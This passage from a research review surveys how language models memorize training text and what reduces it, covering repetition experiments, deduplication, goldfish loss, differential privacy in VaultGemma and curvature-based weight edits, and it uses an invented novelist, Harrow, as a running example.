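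Wei and colleagues randomly assigned texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, using fewer different counts for the smaller collections. Because the assignment was random, a difference between texts with 16 copies and texts with none comes from the copies, not from how predictable the texts already were. They also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, so that the counts would be accurate. All the inserted text, including copies, came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.016% of the larger corpus. Benchmark scores for general ability were about the same with and without it.

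The table shows how well loss alone separates inserted texts from texts assigned zero copies in models trained on 500 billion tokens. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
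| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy leaves almost no detectable trace in either model. At 64 copies, book passages are almost perfectly detectable in the larger model, but the signal is much weaker in the smaller one. So a number of copies that looks safe in a small test model may not be safe in the full-sized one.

Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models memorize sooner even when trained on random bits, where knowledge of language cannot help. Their models also got better at memorizing with practice. When they replaced all the training sequences with new ones, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered faster than it had risen the first time. After this switch, their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new 100-bit sequences after seeing them only once.

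### Dilution and timing

Diluting the inserted text with more data from other sources reduced memorization and improved general competence. The 500-billion-token models saw the same insertions as the 100-billion-token models, mixed with five times as much other text. On nearly every test, their memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies. Among the 8-billion-parameter models without insertions, the extra text raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 45% to 52%. The protection is partial, because the 500-billion-token models still memorized inserted text, as the table above shows. A developer with only 500 detective novels may also have no more novels to add.

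In the timing experiment, Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them on the tests. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread throughout training. In checkpoints saved during training, memorization rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended and then faded.

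To apply this to Harrow, a developer would have to train on the novels early and keep reissues and long quotations out of later data. Wei and colleagues did not repeat the timing runs at 8 billion parameters, where memorized text might last longer. A useful fact that appears only in the early data might also be forgotten along with the text around it.

### Predicting and removing what a model will recite

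Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured how exact memorization during fine-tuning grows with model size. They fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on a million sequences of 128 tokens. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They excluded sequences that the model could complete before fine-tuning.

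The share of sequences memorized grew as N^b, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was 0.39 for chatbot conversations, 0.43 for code and 0.83 for web text, so a model ten times larger memorized about 2.5, 2.7 and 6.8 times as many sequences, respectively. The first two exponents are uncertain because there were only five model sizes. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 0.15 to 0.63 for conversations and 0.15 to 0.72 for code. The largest model also memorized 93% to 95% of the sequences that the smallest model memorized.

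Before fine-tuning a model, Borkar and colleagues could also predict which sequences it would memorize. They computed how compressible each sequence was, how improbable it was under the original model, and how much a single training step on it would lower the model's loss on it. They trained a classifier on these features, using the results of one earlier fine-tuning run as labels. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.900 for chatbot conversations to 0.999 for books.

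They next ranked the training data by predicted risk, removed the top 10% and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. Memorization of book text fell from 0.072% of sequences to zero, and memorization of code from 3.72% to 1.87%. Removing a random 10% changed the rates by 7% or less. After the targeted removal, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by at most 1.6% on new text of the same kind, and accuracy on five benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Unlike goldfish loss, which changes how the model trains on all of its data, this method only removes data beforehand.

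Removing memorized sequences did little harm to performance in Borkar and colleagues' experiment, while Feldman and Zhang found that removing memorized images hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. These findings are compatible because the two experiments removed different kinds of examples. Feldman and Zhang's memorized images tended to be atypical, and the model needed them to label similar images. Borkar and colleagues' memorized sequences tended to contain phrases that recur elsewhere in the data. Among book sequences whose loss started fairly high but fell quickly after one training step, memorized sequences had a median of about 1,400 phrase matches elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 23 for the others. Removing repetitive text does little harm because much of it remains in other documents. The result therefore does not show that a developer could remove rare and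 useful examples with as little harm to performance.

### Facts survive rewording

Wei and colleagues' paraphrase runs are the most direct evidence on the memorization of facts, because they separate repetition of facts from repetition of wording. The researchers had a language model write a different version of a biography for each copy, so a biography assigned 64 copies appeared in 64 wordings. An automatic check ensured that every version contained all the person's details. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens that included these versions.

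The effect of rewording depended on how much of the biography the prompt contained. In the easiest test, the prompt gave the whole original biography except for one detail, which the model had to pick from a list. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies was right 100% of the time, and the same-sized model trained on paraphrases was right 89% of the time. When the prompt gave only a name, the model trained on paraphrases did better on biographies with many copies.

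A likely reason is that exact copies always put the same words before a fact, so the model can use those words as the cue. Paraphrases change the surrounding words but keep the name, which ties the fact more closely to the person. Consistent with this, when the prompt gave only the name and nationality, models trained on exact copies were generally worse at supplying details from later in the biography, where the prompt differed most from the original text. Email addresses and ID numbers were exceptions.

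The advantage of paraphrases did not appear at every model size. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on them could not produce any of the personal details when it had to write them out. Paraphrasing also did not work for every kind of content. Both models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, scored no better than chance on the original questions.

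Even so, the results for the larger model show that a model can memorize less of a source's wording without retaining less of its content. Suppose a developer replaces the harbourmaster novel with 64 retellings to stop the model from reciting it. The model might then be unable to recite Harrow's sentences but better at answering who killed the harbourmaster.

Larger models may also treat rewordings more like exact copies. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the changes that different documents would make to a model's parameters during training. In weaker models, a document and its translation often pushed the parameters in directions no more alike than those of two unrelated documents. In more capable models, the directions were consistently more alike. The study did not measure what the models could later recall, so this is indirect evidence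 about how models memorize facts. It suggests that removing exact duplicates is a less complete remedy for memorization in larger models. If thirty reviews retell the plot of Harrow's novel, a large model may learn the plot much as it would from thirty copies of one review.

### Limits of the evidence on skill and style

Hubble offers only a narrow test of skill learning. Models trained on benchmark questions and answers improved on those questions, but mostly not on unseen questions from the same benchmarks. On WinoGrande, which tests the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to, the models did worse on inserted questions put in a new format than on questions they had never seen. Repeating a few examples taught the models those examples rather than the underlying skill, but learning a skill from many varied sources may work quite differently.

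Neither Hubble nor the capacity experiments measure style. The random sequences used by Morris and colleagues have no style. On real text, their measure would count knowledge of Harrow's style if it made a passage more predictable, but could not separate it from knowledge of the plot or the exact words. Hubble's closest test used chat logs, and the model had to match a description of a person to the right username. Its best accuracy was 34%, for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing. But the descriptions cover things like hobbies and tastes in music, not how the person writes.

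Hubble's repetition counts are also hard to apply to an author. If each of Harrow's ten novels appears once, every passage has a count of one, and the table suggests that memorization at that count is almost undetectable. But Harrow's clipped dialogue appears on thousands of pages in different words. The paraphrase runs give some reason to expect a model to learn such a pattern well, since the model memorized facts more strongly when their wording varied. Researchers could test this by inserting different numbers of works by an invented author into the training data and measuring how well the model imitates that author in new stories.

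## Training methods that weaken what each source leaves behind

Models memorize more of the text that is repeated more often in their training data, so the simplest remedy is to delete the duplicates before training. Developers can also leave some tokens out of the loss, as goldfish loss does, or use differential privacy to limit how far any one piece of data can move the model's parameters.

### Removing duplicates

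Deduplication software finds text that occurs more than once in the training data and keeps one copy. Exact matching finds identical documents, or identical runs of tokens in different documents. Near-duplicate matching compares the short phrases in two documents and drops one document if enough phrases match.

Katherine Lee and colleagues (2022) found that deduplication substantially reduced memorization while preserving performance on other tasks, and Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that it made extraction attacks less successful (both cited in Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025, *Positional Fragility in LLMs*). The Hubble results suggest that the benefit can be large, since passages that had only one copy in the training data left almost no detectable trace.

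Matching software misses much of the repeated material in training data. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news article that many sites republish with different headers, advertisements and footers. A reissue of Harrow's novel with a long new foreword might not match the original as a whole document, though a search for shared runs of tokens would find it. Neither search would catch translations or reviews that retell the plot, so deduplication does little to stop a model from learning who killed the harbourmaster.

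It also leaves one copy in place, and very large models may sometimes memorize text from a single copy. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers continued training Llama models on long Wikipedia articles, split into groups of 200 that the models saw once, four times or six times. They then gave each model the beginning of an article and checked whether it could write the last 50 tokens exactly. Models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters memorized less than 1% of the articles on average, even after six passes. Two 70-billion-parameter models memorized about 5% after one pass, and 47% and 67% after six.

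That 5% may overstate the effect of a single copy in ordinary pretraining. Llama's original training data almost certainly included Wikipedia, so the models had probably already been trained on these articles. The researchers also tested the models right after training on the articles, whereas in Hubble, memorized text faded as training continued on other data.

Removing repetition can also reduce competence when a domain is rare. The 500 detective novels contain about 50 million tokens, or 0.01% of a 500-billion-token corpus, so a developer who wants good detective fiction may choose to train on them several times. Google deliberately repeated some of the training data for VaultGemma. Sinha and McKenna report that the team sampled some sources more heavily than others, depending on quality, and could include a single document up to seven times.

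Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, tracked memorization during fine-tuning alongside how well models predicted new text from the same domain. They trained models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples. Memorization often rose steeply before prediction of new text was at its best, so a developer who keeps repeating the data until the model is as good as possible at the category will also get a lot of memorization.

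They also found that before a model could recite an example exactly, its output usually shared many four- to six-token phrases with that example. Stopping training when the average overlap reached 20% reduced memorization with little drop in performance. Adding a loss penalty based on such phrases cut memorization by up to 40%.

### How goldfish loss works

Hans and colleagues designed goldfish loss to prevent recitation even when copies remain in the data. The model reads each passage in full, but the loss counts only some of its tokens:

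L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the passage, Gᵢ is 1 if that token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each token left out of the loss from general knowledge. A wrong prediction changes the text the model is continuing, so the rest of the output usually diverges from the passage too.

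The software chooses which tokens to leave out using a hash function, a fixed formula that always turns the same input into the same random-looking number. It applies the function to the h tokens before each position, scales the result to lie between 0 and 1, and leaves out the token at that position if the result is below 1/k. On average, this leaves out one token in k.

Suppose Harrow's novel contains the sentence "The sister hid the mooring rope under the boathouse floor", and each word is one token. The table uses invented hash values with h = 2 and k = 4, so the software leaves out a word when the hash value is below 0.25.

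| Preceding two words | Hash value | Next word | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sister | 0.62 | hid | yes |
| sister hid | 0.81 | the | yes |
| hid the | 0.35 | mooring | yes |
| the mooring | 0.12 | rope | no |
| mooring rope | 0.47 | under | yes |
| rope under | 0.90 | the | yes |
| under the | 0.08 | boathouse | no |
| the boathouse | 0.55 | floor | yes |

Training never teaches the model to write "rope" after "The sister hid the mooring". It might guess "line" instead and continue with a different sentence.

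The loss has to skip the same words every time the passage recurs. If the software chose them at random for each copy, a word would have a one-in-four chance of being skipped each time but only about a one-in-a-million chance of being skipped in all of ten copies, so the model would eventually learn the whole sentence. Skipping every fourth token by position would also fail, because a reprint with a longer foreword would change which tokens are skipped. The hash depends only on the preceding words, so the same words are skipped wherever the passage appears.

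With h = 2, however, the model would never learn what comes after "under the" in any book. Hans and colleagues point out that even with h = 7, a model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". They use h = 13, because runs of 13 tokens rarely recur outside copied text.

Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss, makes long recitations unlikely even when the omitted tokens are easy to guess, but it protects short phrases much less. Hans and colleagues consider a model that gets each memorized token right with probability 0.999 and each omitted token right with probability 0.95. With ordinary training, the model recites 256 tokens perfectly 77% of the time, compared with about 1% if a third of the tokens are omitted. For 16 tokens, the probability only falls from 98% to 75%.

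### Tests of goldfish loss

In their most extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 articles with ordinary training and none with goldfish loss at k = 4. They also trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times. At k = 4, the first error in 81% of attempted recitations came at a token omitted from the loss, which supports their account of how the method works.

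The goldfish model learns from only three quarters of its training tokens, so it needed 26.7 billion tokens to reach the validation loss that a normally trained model reached with 20 billion. Hans and colleagues found no systematic difference on benchmarks. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025), which tests the same models independently, reports that leaving out more tokens reduces memorization further but makes predictions worse.

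Xu and colleagues ran a larger test, called sparse Gutenberg. They trained models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens, 98% from educational web pages and 2% from public-domain books. Groups of 500 book excerpts appeared between 1 and 128 times. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long, enough to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. For goldfish loss they used k = 50 and h = 50, which left only 2% of tokens out of the loss.

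The recitation scores are Rouge-L, the share of the true continuation that the model reproduces in the right order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model with standard training was given 50 tokens and asked for the next 500, and it scored above 0.95 on most excerpts. From the same 50 tokens, it could continue for 8,000 tokens without an error on 248 of the 500 excerpts. With goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4. That is a large reduction, but some scores were still above the level for unrelated text, and memorization still rose with model size and repetition.

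The table compares the general competence of the two sets of models. Lower perplexity is better. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a short text.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, standard | 18.71 | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| 1B, goldfish | 18.96 | 52.4% | 32.3% |
| 3B, standard | 15.42 | 59.9% | 40.4% |
| 3B, goldfish | 15.01 | 59.9% | 40.1% |
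| 8B, standard | 13.15 | 65.7% | 46.0% |
| 8B, goldfish | 12.44 | 66.6% | 46.7% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that goldfish loss may even improve larger models. The differences are small and come from one training run per model, so it is safer to conclude that leaving out 2% of tokens did no clear harm. The benchmarks also don't measure how well the models handle new books, which is the category competence most relevant to Harrow.

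### Goldfish loss in Apertus

Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, uses the same settings on a much larger scale. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, which were trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team planted book excerpts in the training data up to 128 times. For the larger model, the average Rouge-L score was 0.178 for excerpts that were not in the training data and 0.188 for those that appeared 128 times. To check that the low scores did not simply come from the model's tendency to repeat itself, the team switched to a sampling method that gave more varied text, and the scores stayed low.

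Goldfish loss is probably not the only reason Apertus reproduced so little of its training text. With one token in 50 left out of the loss, a model that had memorized everything else would recite about 50 tokens on average before reaching its first gap. Apertus's longest exact reproductions averaged only 6 or 7 tokens, even after 128 exposures, compared with 5 for unseen excerpts. Dilution in 15 trillion tokens may explain part of this, as it did in Hubble. There is no second Apertus trained with the ordinary loss to separate the two effects, so the paired models in sparse Gutenberg are better evidence for the method.

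Apertus shows that a developer can use goldfish loss and still get a competitive model. Its 70-billion-parameter version averaged 67.5% on general language tasks, against 67.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. On factual knowledge, that version scored lower than Llama (58.9% against 66.7%), but the 8-billion-parameter version scored higher than its Llama counterpart (56.9% against 53.2%). The two families differ in training data, languages and much else, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of goldfish loss.

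The method failed on 22 of 10,672 planted excerpts, which had Rouge-L scores of at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many versions of these texts, with different line breaks and spacing. Because the hash covers 50 tokens, one extra line break changes the hash at the next 50 positions, which changes which tokens are omitted from the loss. If the omitted tokens in two versions are unrelated, only about one token in 2,500 is omitted in both. Hashing fewer tokens (a smaller h) would make each difference affect fewer positions, but it would also stop the model from learning a larger number of ordinary phrases.

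Harrow's novel could have the same problem if the training data contained both a scan of the hardback and an e-book with different line breaks. Removing near-duplicates first would help, so the two methods complement each other.

Larger models may need more tokens left out. In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers used k = 2, which leaves out half of all tokens, for their 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter models. Recitation of the training articles fell to about the same level as recitation of articles left out of the experiment's training. The 405-billion-parameter model still rose slightly above that level, probably because it had already learned some of the omitted tokens from Wikipedia in its original training. The experiment did not measure competence, so it does not show how omitting half the tokens affects it.

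### How differential privacy works

Goldfish loss comes with no guarantee. Differential privacy gives one, and it covers any trace a source might leave, including facts and style. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, state the standard definition. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit of data, and any set O of possible trained models,

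Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

where A is the training procedure and δ is the small extra allowance. Since O can be any set, it could contain every model that names Harrow's murderer, or every model that imitates Harrow well. Adding the protected unit can make such a model only slightly more likely.

Developers usually achieve this by changing the training step. The software computes a separate gradient for each example in a batch, which shows how to change the parameters to lower the loss on that example. It then clips the gradients, shortening any that exceed a fixed length. Finally, it averages the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the average's value for every parameter, and updates the model with the result.

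Clipping limits each example's influence, and the noise hides what remains. In VaultGemma, each batch contained about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the largest contribution one sequence could make. If 1% of a batch pushes the parameters in the same direction, more than 5,000 contributions add up, and the noise is small by comparison. A detail that only one sequence supports is hard to distinguish from the noise. The method therefore favours what many sequences share, which is close to the aim of keeping category-level competence while suppressing what is specific to one source.

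That protection makes training less efficient. McKenna and colleagues trained models with up to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words under various amounts of noise. For a given amount of compute, the best model size was typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. More compute sometimes brought almost no improvement unless the developer also had more data or accepted a weaker privacy guarantee.

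### What VaultGemma gained and lost

VaultGemma is a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. To test for memorization, Google's team drew about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. They counted both exact matches and continuations that differed by no more than 10%. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma, but found some in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy.

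The team compared the model's general ability with that of Gemma 3 1B, a newer model of similar size, and GPT-2, a much older one with 1.5 billion parameters. ARC-Easy has simpler science questions than ARC-Challenge, and TriviaQA has factual questions without answer choices.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
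| TriviaQA | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The loss looks greatest for facts. VaultGemma keeps about 58% of Gemma 3's above-chance score on ARC-Easy, 39% on HellaSwag and 28% on TriviaQA. Random guessing would score about 25% on the first two and almost nothing on TriviaQA. This pattern fits how the method works, because many trivia answers appear in relatively few sequences. However, VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training recipe, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

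### A guarantee for a sequence and a guarantee for an author

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 applies to a single sequence. For an author whose work fills 50 sequences, or about half of one Harrow novel, Chua and colleagues' simple conversion raises ε to 100, which guarantees almost no protection.

If someone starts with even odds that a particular text was in the training data and then examines the trained model, ε = 2 limits the resulting odds to e² (ignoring δ), or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. With ε = 100, the limit is about 10⁴³ to 1, which permits near-certainty.

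The allowance δ grows too. To get from a dataset with all of the author's sequences to one with none, the proof removes one sequence at a time. Each removal multiplies the bound by e^ε and adds another δ, so after k removals the total allowance is

δₖ = δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

For VaultGemma's values, the allowance is about 0.46 at 12 sequences and 3.4 at 13. No probability can exceed 1, so by this calculation an author with 13 or more sequences has no guarantee. Repeated documents bring an author to that point sooner, because VaultGemma's guarantee treats each repeat of a sequence as a separate unit.

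This does not mean that VaultGemma reveals the author's work, only that this calculation cannot rule it out.

Developers can protect an author's whole body of work by treating it as one unit. Chua and colleagues studied two ways to do this when fine-tuning language models. One limits how many examples each person contributes and makes the guarantee for each example strong enough to cover all of that person's examples together. The other combines all of a person's examples into one gradient before clipping, so a prolific author has no more influence than anyone else.

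Either way, the number of people becomes more important than the amount of text. McKenna and colleagues assume that each person contributes one sequence, but note that their analysis also applies when people contribute several, if dataset size is counted in people. The detective novels have 50 authors. Even with all of them in every batch, VaultGemma's noise setting would produce about 10,000 times as much noise in the average gradient as it did in VaultGemma itself. The guarantee would also be weaker, because each author would take part in every training step. Author-level protection is more realistic for a service with millions of users than for a genre with 50 writers.

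### Training on rewritten text

Developers can also replace the original text with paraphrases or with new text from another model, called a teacher. The new model isn't trained on Harrow's sentences unless the rewriting preserves them. But good paraphrases keep the facts, and Hubble's paraphrase runs showed that a larger model can recall such facts even better from varied wordings. A teacher that writes original detective stories could leave out the facts too, if it doesn't recite Harrow or reuse the plots, but it might still pass on Harrow's style.

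### What remains of facts and style

Models trained with goldfish loss also learn facts. Hans and colleagues compared the meaning of a model's continuations with that of the original text, using a score based on another language model. An untrained control scored 5%, a model with standard training 97%, and the goldfish model 75%, although it reproduced none of the passages exactly. The model can still learn a fact that the text repeats, because the loss leaves out only some of the repetitions. If a murderer's name appears 200 times in a novel, each time after different words, the loss still includes about 150 of those appearances with k = 4 and about 196 with k = 50.

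The goldfish models' loss on a text also still revealed whether they had trained on it. At k = 4, this loss separated the repeated Wikipedia passages from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.996, almost the same as with standard training. Hans and colleagues therefore warn against relying on goldfish loss to prevent membership inference.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues shows even more clearly that a model can retain traces of a text it does not recite. They had noticed that models recite a passage most readily when it comes at the start of the context window, so they put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before the part they wanted to protect and varied that unrelated text from copy to copy. Even after 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model's Rouge-L score stayed at 0.18, the level for unrelated passages. But its perplexity on the true continuation was 3.6, compared with 82 for passages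 it had seen once, which means it had become far better at predicting the protected text.

None of these experiments measured style. Deduplication would probably do little to Harrow's style, because pages of clipped dialogue can share a rhythm without sharing any sentences. Goldfish loss would probably leave the style in place, as it does facts, because most examples of the pattern still count towards the loss. Differential privacy could limit imitation in principle, but Harrow's ten novels fill about a thousand sequences, far too many for a guarantee like VaultGemma's to cover.

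## Whether memorized text can be stored apart from general ability

Goldfish loss and differential privacy limit what a model memorizes during training. A developer could instead let the model memorize text, as long as it stores that text in a part that the developer can later delete without harming general ability. Ordinary training might already separate memorized text this way. If it doesn't, the developer has to build the separation into the model.

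### Removing memorized stories from an ordinary model

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested ordinary training on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories and studied how the model memorized those strings.

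They then looked for the neurons responsible. These neurons are the intermediate units of the MLP, a small network in each layer of a language model that processes each token position separately. One method learned by trial which neurons to switch off, and the other, integrated gradients, estimated how much each neuron contributed to predicting the memorized text. Switching off the right neurons should raise the loss on that text without changing validation loss.

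Both methods harmed the model more when removing natural stories than when removing random strings. Integrated gradients was very effective at removing the random strings but much less effective at removing the stories. Loss on the repeated stories fell together with validation loss throughout training, so the model had no separate memorization stage.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends to memorize text by reusing general features. In the simplified network they analyze, training settles on the solution whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Suppose that memorizing a story takes a total change of 1. Putting all of it on one unused feature adds 1² = 1 to the sum. Spreading it over ten features that the model already uses, 0.1 on each, adds only about 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if their existing weights are small. Training therefore spreads the memory out, and deleting it later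 disturbs features that every story relies on. The proof covers a two-layer linear network in which both solutions are possible, so this is only a plausible explanation for real language models.

### Editing a model by loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the interpretability company Goodfire had more success with models trained in the ordinary way, as they report in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. A direction is a combination of weights that change together. For a single memorized passage, a few directions are very steep, but these differ from passage to passage, so they are almost flat on average. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and 0 for the rest averages 0.1, while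 a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text averages 1. Merullo and colleagues therefore kept the directions with high average curvature and deleted those with low average curvature.

Computing the curvature exactly would take too much memory, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the inputs to each weight matrix and the gradients at its output. From these they found the main directions of variation among the inputs, vⱼ, and among the gradients, uᵢ, with sizes μⱼ and λᵢ. Any weight matrix W can then be written as a sum of components:

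W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where component (i, j) has a curvature of about λᵢ × μⱼ

They ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the 32 layers of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

The table shows how often the model still recited passages it had memorized. The tests covered 48-token continuations of training passages and 8-token endings of famous quotations. For comparison, the researchers also used a separate set of memorized training passages to train a mask that switches off individual weights, and tried an edit that removes a matrix's smallest components without considering curvature.

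| Version of the model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Smallest components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Trained mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Unlike the mask, the curvature edit needs no list of passages to forget, although the researchers used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. It also can't make the model forget Harrow but not other authors, because it acts on all memorized text at once. Curvature may matter less than the theory suggests, since the simpler edit did about as well on this model. In a one-billion-parameter model, however, the curvature edit suppressed quotations better than the simpler edit (27.7% recited, compared with 39.6%).

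Perplexity rose by 20%, and the edit damaged some abilities more than others. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions whose answers were in the prompt. It kept only 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It mostly retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

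So the edit separated recitation from reasoning, but not from rare facts or arithmetic. The result for facts fits the theory that a model has to store each arbitrary fact separately. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized sums or did arithmetic with precise mechanisms rarely used for other text.

### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Merullo and colleagues measured recitation, which fails as soon as one token is wrong, while Ghosal and colleagues measured loss, which stays low if the model still finds most of the text easy to predict. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect some to resurface after further training. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the average exact match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They also removed directions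 that run across many neurons, which can be more selective than switching off whole neurons. Even so, Ghosal and colleagues would count a 20% rise in perplexity as damage to the model.

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) shows that separating memorization from general ability depends on the layer and on the data used to measure curvature. The researchers trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only about 45 high-curvature directions in the first layer, accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to under 30%. They found no such separation in the last layer.

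In a second experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels and edited all the layers together. The edit separated right labels from wrong ones only when they measured curvature on correctly labelled images alone, so a developer copying this would first have to know which data the model should not have memorized. They also analyzed a linear model in which a weak but useful feature lies among the flat directions, so deleting those directions removes the feature too. Something similar may explain the damage to rare facts in the language model.

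*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) challenges Ghosal and colleagues more directly. The researchers worked with natural text, taking 64 sequences that Pythia, a family of open models, had memorized and tracing which parameters had done most to lower the loss on them. In the one-billion-parameter model, setting at most 0.02% of the parameters to zero stopped nearly all recitation. Some successful edits changed the loss on other text by less than 0.1.

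They chose the parameters using the same 64 sequences they tested, and do not settle how the edit affects other predictions. In models with up to one billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop recitation, so the edit probably broke a step the model uses to retrieve many passages rather than erasing each passage. Measuring the loss on the 64 sequences after the edit would help settle this.

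### Memories built on general reasoning

Experiments with wrong answers show in more detail how a memory can depend on general ability. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add four-digit numbers, but gave 5% of the training sums answers in which every digit was wrong. A model can reproduce such an answer only by memorizing it.

At first the model gave the correct sums even for the examples it had been shown with wrong answers, reaching nearly 100% accuracy on them after about 4,000 training steps. It later switched to the wrong answers but still computed the right ones. When the researchers decoded the activations after an intermediate layer, they found the correct first digit for about half of these examples. By the final layer, the wrong digit had replaced it almost every time.

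In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model has to identify the mentor to work out the answer, but not to recite a memorized wrong answer. Yet when Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the activations, the model also became substantially worse at recalling the wrong answers.

Recall seems to depend on the parts of the network used for general ability, with little dependence in the other direction. Nearly all the parts that answered new questions also recalled memorized answers, but recall used additional parts. An edit limited to those additional parts might therefore remove a memory and leave the reasoning intact, while an edit to the shared parts would harm both. This could help explain why researchers have succeeded in suppressing memorized wrong labels. In another of Merullo and colleagues' experiments, the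 curvature edit cut an image model's recall of wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. A passage from a novel differs from a wrong label because it mostly follows the patterns of the language and contains no error that overrides them.

### Why reserved neurons were not enough

If ordinary training mixes memorized text with general ability, a developer could try to keep them apart from the start. Ghosal and colleagues first tried a design adapted from earlier work by Alex Cloud and colleagues. They divided the neurons in each MLP into a general group and a reserved group. Training on repeated stories could change only the reserved neurons, and training on all other stories could change only the general ones. Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM apply related ideas to specific capabilities.

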